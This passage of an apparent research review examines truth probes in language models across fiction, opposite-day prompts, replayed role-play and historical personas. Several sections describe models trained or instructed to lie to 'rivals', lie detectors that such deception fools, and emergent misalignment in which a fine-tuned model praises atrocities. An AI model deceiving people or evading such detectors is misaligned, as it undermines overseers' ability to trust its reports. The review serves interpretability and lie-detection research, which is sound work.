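Familiar text could still produce that result, since every review of the novel mentions who won. A better item is "Germany did not surrender in May 1945", which follows from the plot although few people would ever have written it about the book. If a probe accepts statements like that one, it is responding to more than remembered sentences. (Half of these items should be affirmative, so that "not" gives nothing away.)

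"In the novel, Germany and Japan won the Second World War" is true of the actual world, because the novel has that plot. A probe that classifies it as true might therefore be tracking truth in the actual world, not in the story. To avoid this, the experimenter can set up the story earlier in the conversation and then present the statement without "In the novel".

### Relabelling fiction as true

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured how far a truth probe's boundary between "true" and "not true" moves when the probe has to classify fictional statements as true. The statements concern the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words. Some are about real things, some are fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and some are about invented entities, such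 as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A program generated the invented names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers checked that none of them belonged to anything real.

They count both kinds as neither true nor false, following *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the probe they used. That paper counts a statement as neither true nor false for a model if the model's stored knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. This definition fits Norminsk well but Bikini Bottom badly, since a model trained on text about *SpongeBob SquarePants* will have learned where Bikini Bottom is.

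The baseline probe learned to separate real true statements from everything else. The researchers retrained it with one group of fictional or invented statements relabelled as true. They applied both probes to the same held-out true statements and counted the judgments that changed from "true" to "not true" or the reverse. As a control, they relabelled random vectors with the same statistics as real activations. The table adds up both kinds of change over sixteen open models.

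| Held-out statements | Invented relabelled | Fictional relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Medical uses | 12.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

For cities and drugs, labelling fictional statements as true changed the probe even less than labelling random noise as true. The number of relabelled statements doesn't explain the gap between fictional and invented ones. The medical data had 804 fictional statements and 1,000 invented ones, but relabelling the invented ones changed ten times as many judgments.

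Dies and colleagues also measured distances between the groups of activations. True, false and invented statements lie fairly close together, while fictional ones form a separate cluster. This may be why a probe can classify fictional statements as true by tilting its boundary slightly, but has to move the boundary further to include invented statements, which lie near it.

This is compatible with the good transfer that Ying's team found. Suppose real statements are at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, and fictional ones are at (1, 5) and (−1, 5). A probe that reads the first coordinate works for both, even though the second coordinate separates fictional statements from real ones. A model organised like this would represent the statement about Frodo's journey as correct and, separately, as part of a story.

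The model and its activations are identical in every condition, and only the probe's training labels differ. The percentages therefore describe how the statements are arranged in the activations, not a change in the model's beliefs, although Dies and colleagues describe the changed judgments as beliefs that the model retracts.

The largest figure also looks fragile. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the revised version of the study, extends the work to 21 models and adds invented names that imitate fictional ones. In almost every case, relabelling now made the probe reject fewer than 10% of the true statements it had previously accepted. For drugs and words, invented statements still often had more effect than fictional ones.

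The researchers also tested this idea on the models' answers, by putting 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt and then asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. Across the original sixteen models, 100 statements about fictional cities such as Bikini Bottom led the models to withdraw 43% of the true city statements they had accepted without the list, and 100 about invented cities raised this to 59%. This change in answers doesn't mean the models had come to doubt that Surat is in India, because a long run of statements that are neither true nor false may simply lead a model to expect another.

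### How far an event is from reality

If models do mark fiction separately, they could be marking how far a described event departs from what happens in the world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in models of up to 13 billion parameters in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. They sorted events into probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday, which makes no sense in any world).

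For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-of-means vector from matched sentences, as others do for truth, and called it a modal difference vector. They classified a new pair of sentences by checking which one lay further along the vector.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors sorted sentences from other datasets at least as accurately as the model's own sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far more accurately. Some test pairs were built to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable but uses related words, while the same sentence with "traveler" instead of "microscope" is only improbable. The vectors avoided the systematic errors that probability made on such pairs. The distinctions appeared in a regular order as models got larger, as training went on, and from one layer to the next. Inconceivable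 events separated from the rest first, and improbable events separated from impossible ones last.

The vectors also matched people's judgments of what is possible. Using only a sentence's position along three of the vectors in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the researchers fitted a simple model to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For staying awake for 5 hours, 5 days and 5 years, it predicted 94%, 67% and 25%, while the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions from sentence probability stayed at about 60% for all three. So the vectors capture degrees of possibility, though the prediction for 5 years was too high.

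The evidence that models use these vectors is weaker. Lepori and colleagues steered two small models with them, and the continuations became less expected in the right order, from improbable to inconceivable. After "Someone fed the child with a", steering towards the impossible gave "song", "video game" and "snake". But after "Someone hit the ball with a", steering towards the inconceivable gave "hammer", "bat" and "club", which are sensible. They compared the steered text with unsteered text, and adding almost any large vector would probably make a model's text less expected.

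All of these sentences were presented on their own, so the categories describe distance from the actual world, not from a story. The "real or fictional?" test in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) does something similar for single entities. Combining Lepori's vectors with a truth probe would address fiction more directly. Peter Pan's flight is true in the story but physically impossible, so if a model represents both facts, a FLEED probe should classify "Peter Pan can fly" as true and the modal vectors should classify it as impossible. Neither team ran this test. It would require building the probe and the vectors in the same model, since Ying's main results come from a model five times the size of the largest one Lepori's team studied.

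## Opposite day, replayed role-play and science-fiction stories

The tests of fiction and pretence so far put at most a short instruction before each statement. A conversation can build up a framing over several turns, and the model's context then includes what look like its own earlier replies. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed a truth probe through such conversations. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

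### Scoring both answers to a question

The experiments use two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions have answers that no conversation should change, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Topic questions concern the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). A language model drafted the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true, which balances the yes and no answers. The researchers then removed ambiguous questions by hand.

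They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", whatever the model itself would have said, and recorded the residual stream at that answer token. This way the probe can score the false answer as well as the true one. The probe was a logistic regression that learned to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the generic questions, with no earlier conversation in the context. To summarise its performance on a set of questions $Q$, they computed a margin:

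$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the non-factual one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1.5 on the question about sound in space. That question contributes 2 − (−1.5) = 3.5 to the margin. If "Yes" scores 1 and "No" scores −2 on "Is the Earth larger than the Moon?", that question contributes 3, and the margin is 6.5. Now suppose that after some conversation the factual answers score −1 and −0.5 and the non-factual ones score 1 and 1.5. Each question then contributes −2, so the margin is −4, and the probe classifies the false answers as true.

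The margin compares two answers to the same question, so a change that moves both scores by the same amount doesn't affect it. This is useful because one of the conversations below lowered the scores of factual and non-factual answers alike. But the margin is a sum over questions, so it can be negative even if some questions didn't reverse.

### Opposite day

The simplest conversation has three turns. The user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. The assistant agrees by saying that today is not opposite day. In the two examples that follow, the assistant says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

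Gemma gave opposite answers, and its accuracy on generic factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe's margin shrank a lot after the announcement alone and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same reversals in Qwen3 14B, though the results were noisier because that model got more of the questions wrong to begin with.

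Gemma must still have been using the right answers somewhere, because it got 88% of these questions wrong, and a model with no information about the right answers would get only about half wrong. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that their probe had found something closer to "the behaviour that is correct here", which normally coincides with truth because developers train assistants to answer truthfully. Ying and colleagues' test of pretended dishonesty supports the same interpretation. The remedy was to retrain the probe on every generic question twice, once with no earlier text and once after the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by their real truth.

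### Two labels that agree on every training example

Jayabahu formalizes this confusion with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, answering in a letter code that changes on every trial.

Let $t_i$ be the true bit on trial $i$ and $a_i$ the answer that the game prescribes. With an ally, $a_i = t_i$ on every trial. Logistic regression uses only activations and labels, so replacing $t_i$ with $a_i$ doesn't change its loss. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on ally trials therefore have identical weights.

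With a rival, $a_i = 1 - t_i$. The rival trials with $t = 1$ are exactly those with $a = 0$, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is the reverse of its AUROC for truth:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_a = P(s_{t=0} > s_{t=1}) = 1 - P(s_{t=1} > s_{t=0}) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_t,$$

where $s$ is the probe's score and ties count as half. Jayabahu calls the complete agreement of the two labels perfect aliasing. If such a probe scores 0.006 on truth, it scores 0.994 on the prescribed answer, and the training data can't settle which of the two it measures. Fitting only on rival trials would not help, because the labels are exact complements there and a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed.

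An idealised example shows how opposite day could reverse the margin even if the language model still represents which answers are true. Let $t$ be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let $c$ be 1 if the conversation calls for that answer and −1 if not. Suppose the activation is $(t, 2c)$. On ordinary questions $c = t$, so true answers are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). Logistic regression trained on these points with regularisation, which keeps weights small, gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so a true answer scores 1 + 4 = 5. On opposite day the true answer is at (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while the false one scores 3. The first entry still marks truth correctly, but the second outweighs it.

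If we train on both kinds of question and label by truth, the second entry is 2 for half of the true answers and −2 for the other half, so it doesn't help distinguish true answers from false ones. The weights become proportional to (1, 0), and true answers score above false ones in both settings.

### What mixed training recovers

Jayabahu fitted one set of probes on ally trials only and another on ally and rival trials together, then tested both on held-out rival trials. The probes read the last layer just before the model answers. The table gives four of the ten configurations.

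| Model | Source of the false answers to rivals | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, fitted on allies | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards in training | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards in training | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

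The Llama model in the last row had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, so it was wrong about half the time. Its ally-fitted probe did not reverse. This is consistent with the algebra, which shows only that the ally trials leave both readings open. The ambiguity is clearer in an instructed version of Llama, where two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

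The mixed probe can't just be linearly combining the prescribed answer $a$ with whether the user is a rival. Set $r = 0$ for an ally and $r = 1$ for a rival, and let the score be $w_1 a + w_2 r + b$. The true bit is 1 at $(a, r)$ = (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs of scores add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, so no cut-off can have both scores in the first pair above it and both in the second below it. The probe must be reading something else that carries the truth.

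The mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright, and Jayabahu treats this as the most important limitation. The probe could read the bit by layer 4. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit, for example from the number of items in two queues and a rule for comparing them, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect from layer 24, so it wasn't reading a copied token. But the model in that test gave false answers to only 54.5% of rivals and true ones to 73.3% of allies, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on this variant failed. A mixed probe fitted on stated bits also did badly on inferred ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.282.

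The comparison isn't quite fair either, because the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples (700 against 350) and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Labelled rival trials would also be unavailable for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The recovered direction had little influence on the model's behaviour, since adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma changed at most 2 of 1,000 false answers into true ones.

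### Conversations that reverse their own topic

Lampinen and colleagues applied the probe they had retrained on opposite-day prompts to two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange in which a user talks with a different model about that model's consciousness. In the other, a role-play, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had, and asked their questions at different points.

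The margin for topic questions turned negative in both conversations, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
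| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The conversation in which the assistant became a god lowered accuracy on identity questions much more than the other long conversation did. This fits the idea that a conversation mainly affects questions about its own topic. The labels for the consciousness questions count a denial of experience as factual, which nobody can check. The team added the chakras conversation partly to have less ambiguous answers.

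The margin reversed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation, so the reversal did not depend on replaying another model's words. It also appeared at nearly every layer from about the 24th, where the probe first became reliable, to the last. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without any truth labels, did no better, and after the conversations it often fell below chance even on generic questions.

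The changes can be quick. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was voicing. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticises them. This moved the chakras margin substantially back towards the correct answers, but not above chance. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge has not fundamentally changed. The partial recovery supports them, since a single exchange that taught the model nothing about chakras could hardly have restored erased knowledge.

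### Why the retrained probe still fails

The aliasing argument offers a possible explanation, though neither team tested it. Training on opposite-day prompts separates what is true from what the conversation calls for, but not from what the current speaker believes. On opposite day the speaker knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun and says otherwise as a game, so the labels for truth and for the speaker's beliefs agree on every training example. They differ only when the assistant has become someone who believes in chakras.

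In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues argue instead that probes like these follow probability. In their account, a "correctness" direction mostly ranks answers by the total probability of all the continuations that lead to each one. They trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to school science questions, labelled only by which answer the model found more probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the right answer to 78% of new questions, compared with 50% for choosing the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. When they trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the wrong one was more probable, the probes did worse than the log-probability method in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

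This fits the table above, where topic questions reversed in both Gemma's answers and the margin. But it can't be the full explanation, because the retrained probe's training data included opposite-day questions where the false answer was more probable. A probe that read only probability would have failed on half of that data.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the two influences. One test made the false answer more probable by putting wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers in the prompt. In the other, only the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, two probes trained on simple facts scored 0.98 and 1.00 in the first test but only 0.07 and 0.11 in the second. Those probes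 had mostly learned whether an answer follows instructions.

Their own probe uses nearly the same remedy as Lampinen's. They trained it on simple facts, negated facts, and questions with a system prompt that instructs the model to answer incorrectly. They tested it on 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Party member from *1984*. For each test, they placed both a true and a false answer after the same persona prompt. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.976 on Llama, while eight earlier probes ranged from 0.33 to 0.90. It did worst on the fictional personas. Its average was at least 0.900 on each of three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

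So on the same model, nearly the same remedy worked for personas and failed for conversations. The persona prompts were about one line long and came before a single question, whereas the chakras conversation has many turns in which the assistant has already committed itself. The probes also read different positions, the end of a full sentence in one case and a bare "Yes" or "No" in the other. Von Klinski's team had not tried long conversations, and running their probe on the chakras script would show which difference matters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to play historical characters also changes truth readings little.

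### Stories, model size and steering

If playing a role causes the reversal, openly fictional text should have less effect. In two further conversations, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the assistant writes one. After a story about a civilisation hidden inside the Sun, the margin for questions about the story's subject barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious, but still much less than in the role-play.

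This is limited evidence about fiction, because the researchers asked their questions after the story had ended and did not ask what was true in it. A reader who has just finished a novel about people in the Sun will still say that nobody lives there. The result shows that Gemma does not carry the fiction over into ordinary questions, but it does not show how Gemma represents the civilisation during the story. The comparison also covers only two stories, in which a narrator makes the strange claims rather than the assistant speaking for itself.

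The effect also depended on model size. In Gemma 3 12B the margins also reversed, but somewhat less strongly, and in the 4B version they hardly changed. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the 4B model may be bad at following a long conversation.

The main probes read the activation after the answer is in the text, so they can't show whether the direction influences answers. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues instead found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the right answer was "Yes". With no earlier text, adding this vector made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakras questions, as intended, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the vector had similar effects with and without the conversation. A steering vector may therefore have opposite effects in different contexts.

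Yu and colleagues found a related reversal in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers gave the larger boost to whichever answer was already more probable, even if it was wrong. But strengthening existing preferences would not explain a general push towards "No" on the chakras questions. Gemma was getting all of them wrong, and half have "Yes" as the true answer, so it already preferred "Yes" on the other half.

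### Why earlier text matters at all

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model might learn to track the truth of earlier text simply because doing so helps it predict the next word. True statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

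They built a miniature world to test the idea. Each training example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects (such as "the capital of France") and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes (such as "Paris"). With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random picks from the set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$. A model that has memorised the facts and knows which kind of example it is reading loses nothing on the true ones and $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits on the random ones, so its average loss on $y'$ is $(1-\rho)\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$. A model that ignores the difference loses more, by exactly the information that $y'$ carries about the kind of example. If $\mathcal{A}$ is large, a random attribute is almost never the right one, so $y'$ gives the kind away completely and the extra loss approaches

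$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This gain is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. The model can get it by checking whether $y$ is the right attribute for $x$ before it predicts $y'$.

A one-layer transformer trained with $\rho = 0.99$ learned this, but well after it had memorised the facts. Memorisation took about 1,000 batches, and the model then predicted a correct $y'$ even after a false $y$. A linear probe could tell true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after a false $y$. In a simplified version of the network, the contributions of $x$ and $y$ largely cancel when $y$ is correct. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which amplifies what is left after a true pair and makes the prediction for $x'$ sharper.

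Llama 3 8B behaves as the idea predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Steering with a difference-of-means vector at layer 11 tended to raise that probability.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels are based on whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a strike gets this label if an article accurately reports that it never took place.

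The miniature world explains a loss of confidence better than it explains a reversal. Its false statements are random, so a model does best to become less confident after a false start. On opposite day, the true answer determines the false one, so a model that has recognised the game can predict the false answer confidently. The miniature world also has only one bit for whether the whole text is reliable. If Gemma had inferred only "this text is unreliable" from the chakras conversation, it should have become less confident about sound in space as well, yet it still got 95% of the general questions right. It must infer something more specific, such as what this speaker would say about this subject.

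## Historical characters who believed false things

Historical figures are useful for separating a speaker's beliefs from the facts because historians know a lot about what people of each period got wrong. In 1882, for example, Charles Darwin would have agreed that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black had language models speak as Darwin and others, then checked whether a truth probe classified such beliefs as true.

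### Two kinds of falsehood

The study has 15 characters. Ten are real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Era-believed statements are false, but the character would probably have endorsed them, like the one about the aether. Era-false statements are false, and the character would also have rejected them. An invented example for Darwin is "Whales are fish". A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so only the character's endorsement varies.

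The team induced each character in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge. The second was a context containing up to 32 questions and answers, in which the assistant gave biographical details in the first person without naming the character. The other two changed the model's weights. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training, a longer procedure, started from a written description of the character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

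Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character on every identity question with the system prompt, on 98% after persona fine-tuning, and on only half with 32 biographical facts. The probe was a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. The team placed each new statement in the user's turn and applied the probe to its last token.

### A scale from false to true

Fine-tuning can rotate a model's truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. To compare scores from different probes, they rescaled them:

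$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar s_F}{\bar s_T - \bar s_F}.$$

$s(x)$ is the raw score of statement $x$, and $\bar s_F$ and $\bar s_T$ are the probe's average raw scores on known false and true statements. The average false statement gets a normalized score of 0 and the average true one gets 1. Suppose the false and true averages are −4 and 6 before training, and −3 and 5 after it. If a statement's raw score rises from −1 to 0, its normalized score rises from 3/10 = 0.30 to 3/8 = 0.375, a lift of 0.075.

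They also computed a protection gap, $\Delta_{EB} - \Delta_{EF}$. Each $\Delta$ is the average change in score relative to the model without a persona, for era-believed ($EB$) or era-false ($EF$) statements. The main protection gaps are in raw scores, so they are not comparable with the lifts.

### The trace that a character leaves

At layer 56 of Llama, the protection gap was +0.86 with the system prompt, +0.93 after persona fine-tuning, +0.46 with 32 biographical facts and +0.56 after Open Character Training. The gap was positive for at least 14 of the 15 characters with every method.

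Adopting a persona lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including plain truths, so a positive gap does not mean that the score for the aether went up. With the system prompt, at layer 30, era-false statements fell by 1.88 and era-believed ones by only 0.91. The character therefore does affect the probe's reading, by reducing the drop for falsehoods the character would have endorsed.

The effect is small, though. On Qwen 3 8B, the protection gaps range from 0.03 to 0.09 on the calibrated scale. On Llama, the gap after Open Character Training is 0.56 in raw scores but about 0.04 on the calibrated scale. At that ratio, even the raw gap of 0.93 covers only about 7% of the distance from false to true. Era-believed statements score 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, nearly halfway from false to true, but fine-tuning raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it.

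The control experiments also suggest that not all of the gap comes from the particular character. When the researchers replaced a character's biographical facts with encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica, Llama's gap fell from +0.88 to about +0.35. With facts about the other 14 characters, it was +0.67. On Qwen, only the right character's facts produced a positive gap. The Llama figures match those for layer 30, where the probe is unreliable. The researchers found that it performed at chance on chat-formatted statements in layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

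Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of belief. Darwin might say "The aether transmits light", so a probe that responds to expected text would mark it down less than "Whales are fish". Their main reply is that a probe trained to separate era-believed from era-false statements has a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. But Ying's team showed that an ordinary cosine near zero is poor evidence that two probes track different things. The truth probe's similar scores for the two kinds of statement, −1.10 and −0.97, are better evidence. They indicate that the probe does not respond much to endorsement in general, though it could still do so once a persona is in place.

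A more serious worry than likelihood may be that the probe partly tracks what the context calls for, which would also produce a protection gap. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues found following instructions instead of truth was built by nearly the same recipe on the same model, though at layer 18.

The best evidence that prompted role-play is shallow comes from truths the character would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. If the character's worldview had replaced the model's, these truths should have fallen further than truths the character accepted. They did not under prompting, biographical facts or persona fine-tuning, although the topics in this comparison were less closely matched.

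### Training a character and training on bad advice

For comparison, the team also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it misbehave much more broadly. They fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, and 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions then counted as misaligned. They then scored false statements in 13 categories.

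There were two behavioural tests, adapted from earlier work on how deeply models believe facts implanted by training. In the first, the model's own reply already contains the false claim, and the user answers, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A language model judges whether it stands by the claim. The second asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model reasons from it. These are the results for Llama:

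| Training | Lift on the probe | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The gain of era-believed over era-false statements is +0.12 at layer 30 and +0.20 at layer 56. Open Character Training also lowered the scores of truths the character would have rejected, and made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. So a character can start to change which statements the probe scores as true if the training is deep enough.

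Even after persona fine-tuning, the character had some effect on the model's behaviour. The model stood by 14% of era-believed claims but only 0.5% of era-false ones. It stood by 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. When it took back a false claim, it often stayed in character.

Comparing +0.05 with +0.28 somewhat overstates the support for the main conclusion. The +0.28 is the average for the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise of the people responsible for them. The other 11 categories averaged about +0.08, with almost no change for ordinary facts. The result for atrocities is still striking, since the model had been trained on medical advice. The amount of training does not explain the difference. When Llama was trained on 7,049 examples in each case, the lift was +0.17 for the Ada Lovelace model and +0.44 for the misaligned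 model. The Lovelace model stood by 3% of its false claims, and the misaligned model stood by 46%.

The behavioural tests are harder to interpret for the misaligned models because these models stood by false claims in every category, including simple errors of geography. The tests must partly have measured a general tendency to stand by any claim. But Llama stood by falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%), so that tendency doesn't fully explain the results.

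Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model's answers became less evil as the prompts moved further from its training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Evil personas induced by prompts showed no such pattern. This supports a difference between the two, but an effect that fades with distance from the training data seems more local than a change of worldview.

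### Belief by default

Whether a role-playing model is lying depends on whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default belief, which they define as the stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked this by sampling five answers to each question under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and dropped questions where the assistant disagreed with the facts. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if the character believes it, because a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged gets the same false information whatever went on inside the model.

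This definition doesn't settle whether the model believes what it says as a flat-earther, but it gives a fixed standard for testing lie detectors. The team collected 8,916 answers from three models to 1,486 questions, with half the answers given as the assistant and half as one of 15 characters. Most earlier probes seemed to do well, but every true answer came with the assistant prompt and every false one with a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the team also placed both the true and the false answer after the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

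| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same facts as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Facts as replies, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 |

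When the true and false answers both followed the ordinary assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, even though the false answers were out of place there. So the probes' failure after a flat-earther prompt was not only because a true answer looks out of place there.

The last row is the team's own probe. Its training data include forced-opposite questions, where the system prompt might say to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies and label "Yes" as the honest one. Like Lampinen's opposite-day prompts, these questions separate truth from obedience. They also separate truth from probability, because the models put over 99% of the probability on the obedient answer. The forced-opposite questions account for most of the improvement, since a version without the separate set of facts about element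 symbols did equally well.

Another test described a character, Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and told the model its answer need not agree with her. The team's probe still ranked 42 above 13. The probe trained on simple facts as assistant replies scored 0.000 on Gemma 3 27B, meaning it ranked Nora's answer above the correct one every time, and 0.791 on Llama.

The three tests don't cover everything that might make a probe fail. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

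### Why the replayed conversations reversed

Lampinen and colleagues found that, after a replayed conversation about chakras, false answers on the topic scored higher than true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found nothing close to this reversal for Darwin's belief in the aether. Both teams describe their models as role-playing, but Sturgeon's team thinks role-playing leaves the representation of truth mostly unchanged, while Lampinen's team thinks it is why the representation changes. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have pleasant or unpleasant states, goes further and interprets the reversals as a sign that belief-like states depend on the persona. Before choosing between these views, we need to know which difference between the experiments produced the different results.

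Contested claims might reverse more easily than settled ones, and the aether question is settled. But the questions about chakras reversed, as did the more open ones about consciousness, so a question doesn't have to be open to reverse. Gemma did start out less sure about chakras than about general facts. No one has replayed a long conversation in which the assistant gradually persuades itself that the aether exists, so the difference between contested and settled claims is still a possible explanation.

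The position of the statement is a weaker explanation. Lampinen's team read the probe at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, and Sturgeon's at the end of a sentence in the user's turn. Von Klinski's team point out that a reading in the user's turn doesn't show whether the model would have said the sentence itself. But Sturgeon's team report that placing statements in the model's turn made no significant difference. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also found a reversal in the user's turn. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose, and it scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations above false ones. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, it scored true statements 1.84 standard deviations below false ones. The comparison is loose because the probe was not trained to detect truth and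 because a liar, unlike Darwin, knows the relevant facts.

Lampinen's team included opposite-day prompts when training their probe, while Sturgeon's team used only plain facts. We would expect Sturgeon's probe, which was less controlled, to be the one that reversed, but Lampinen's did instead.

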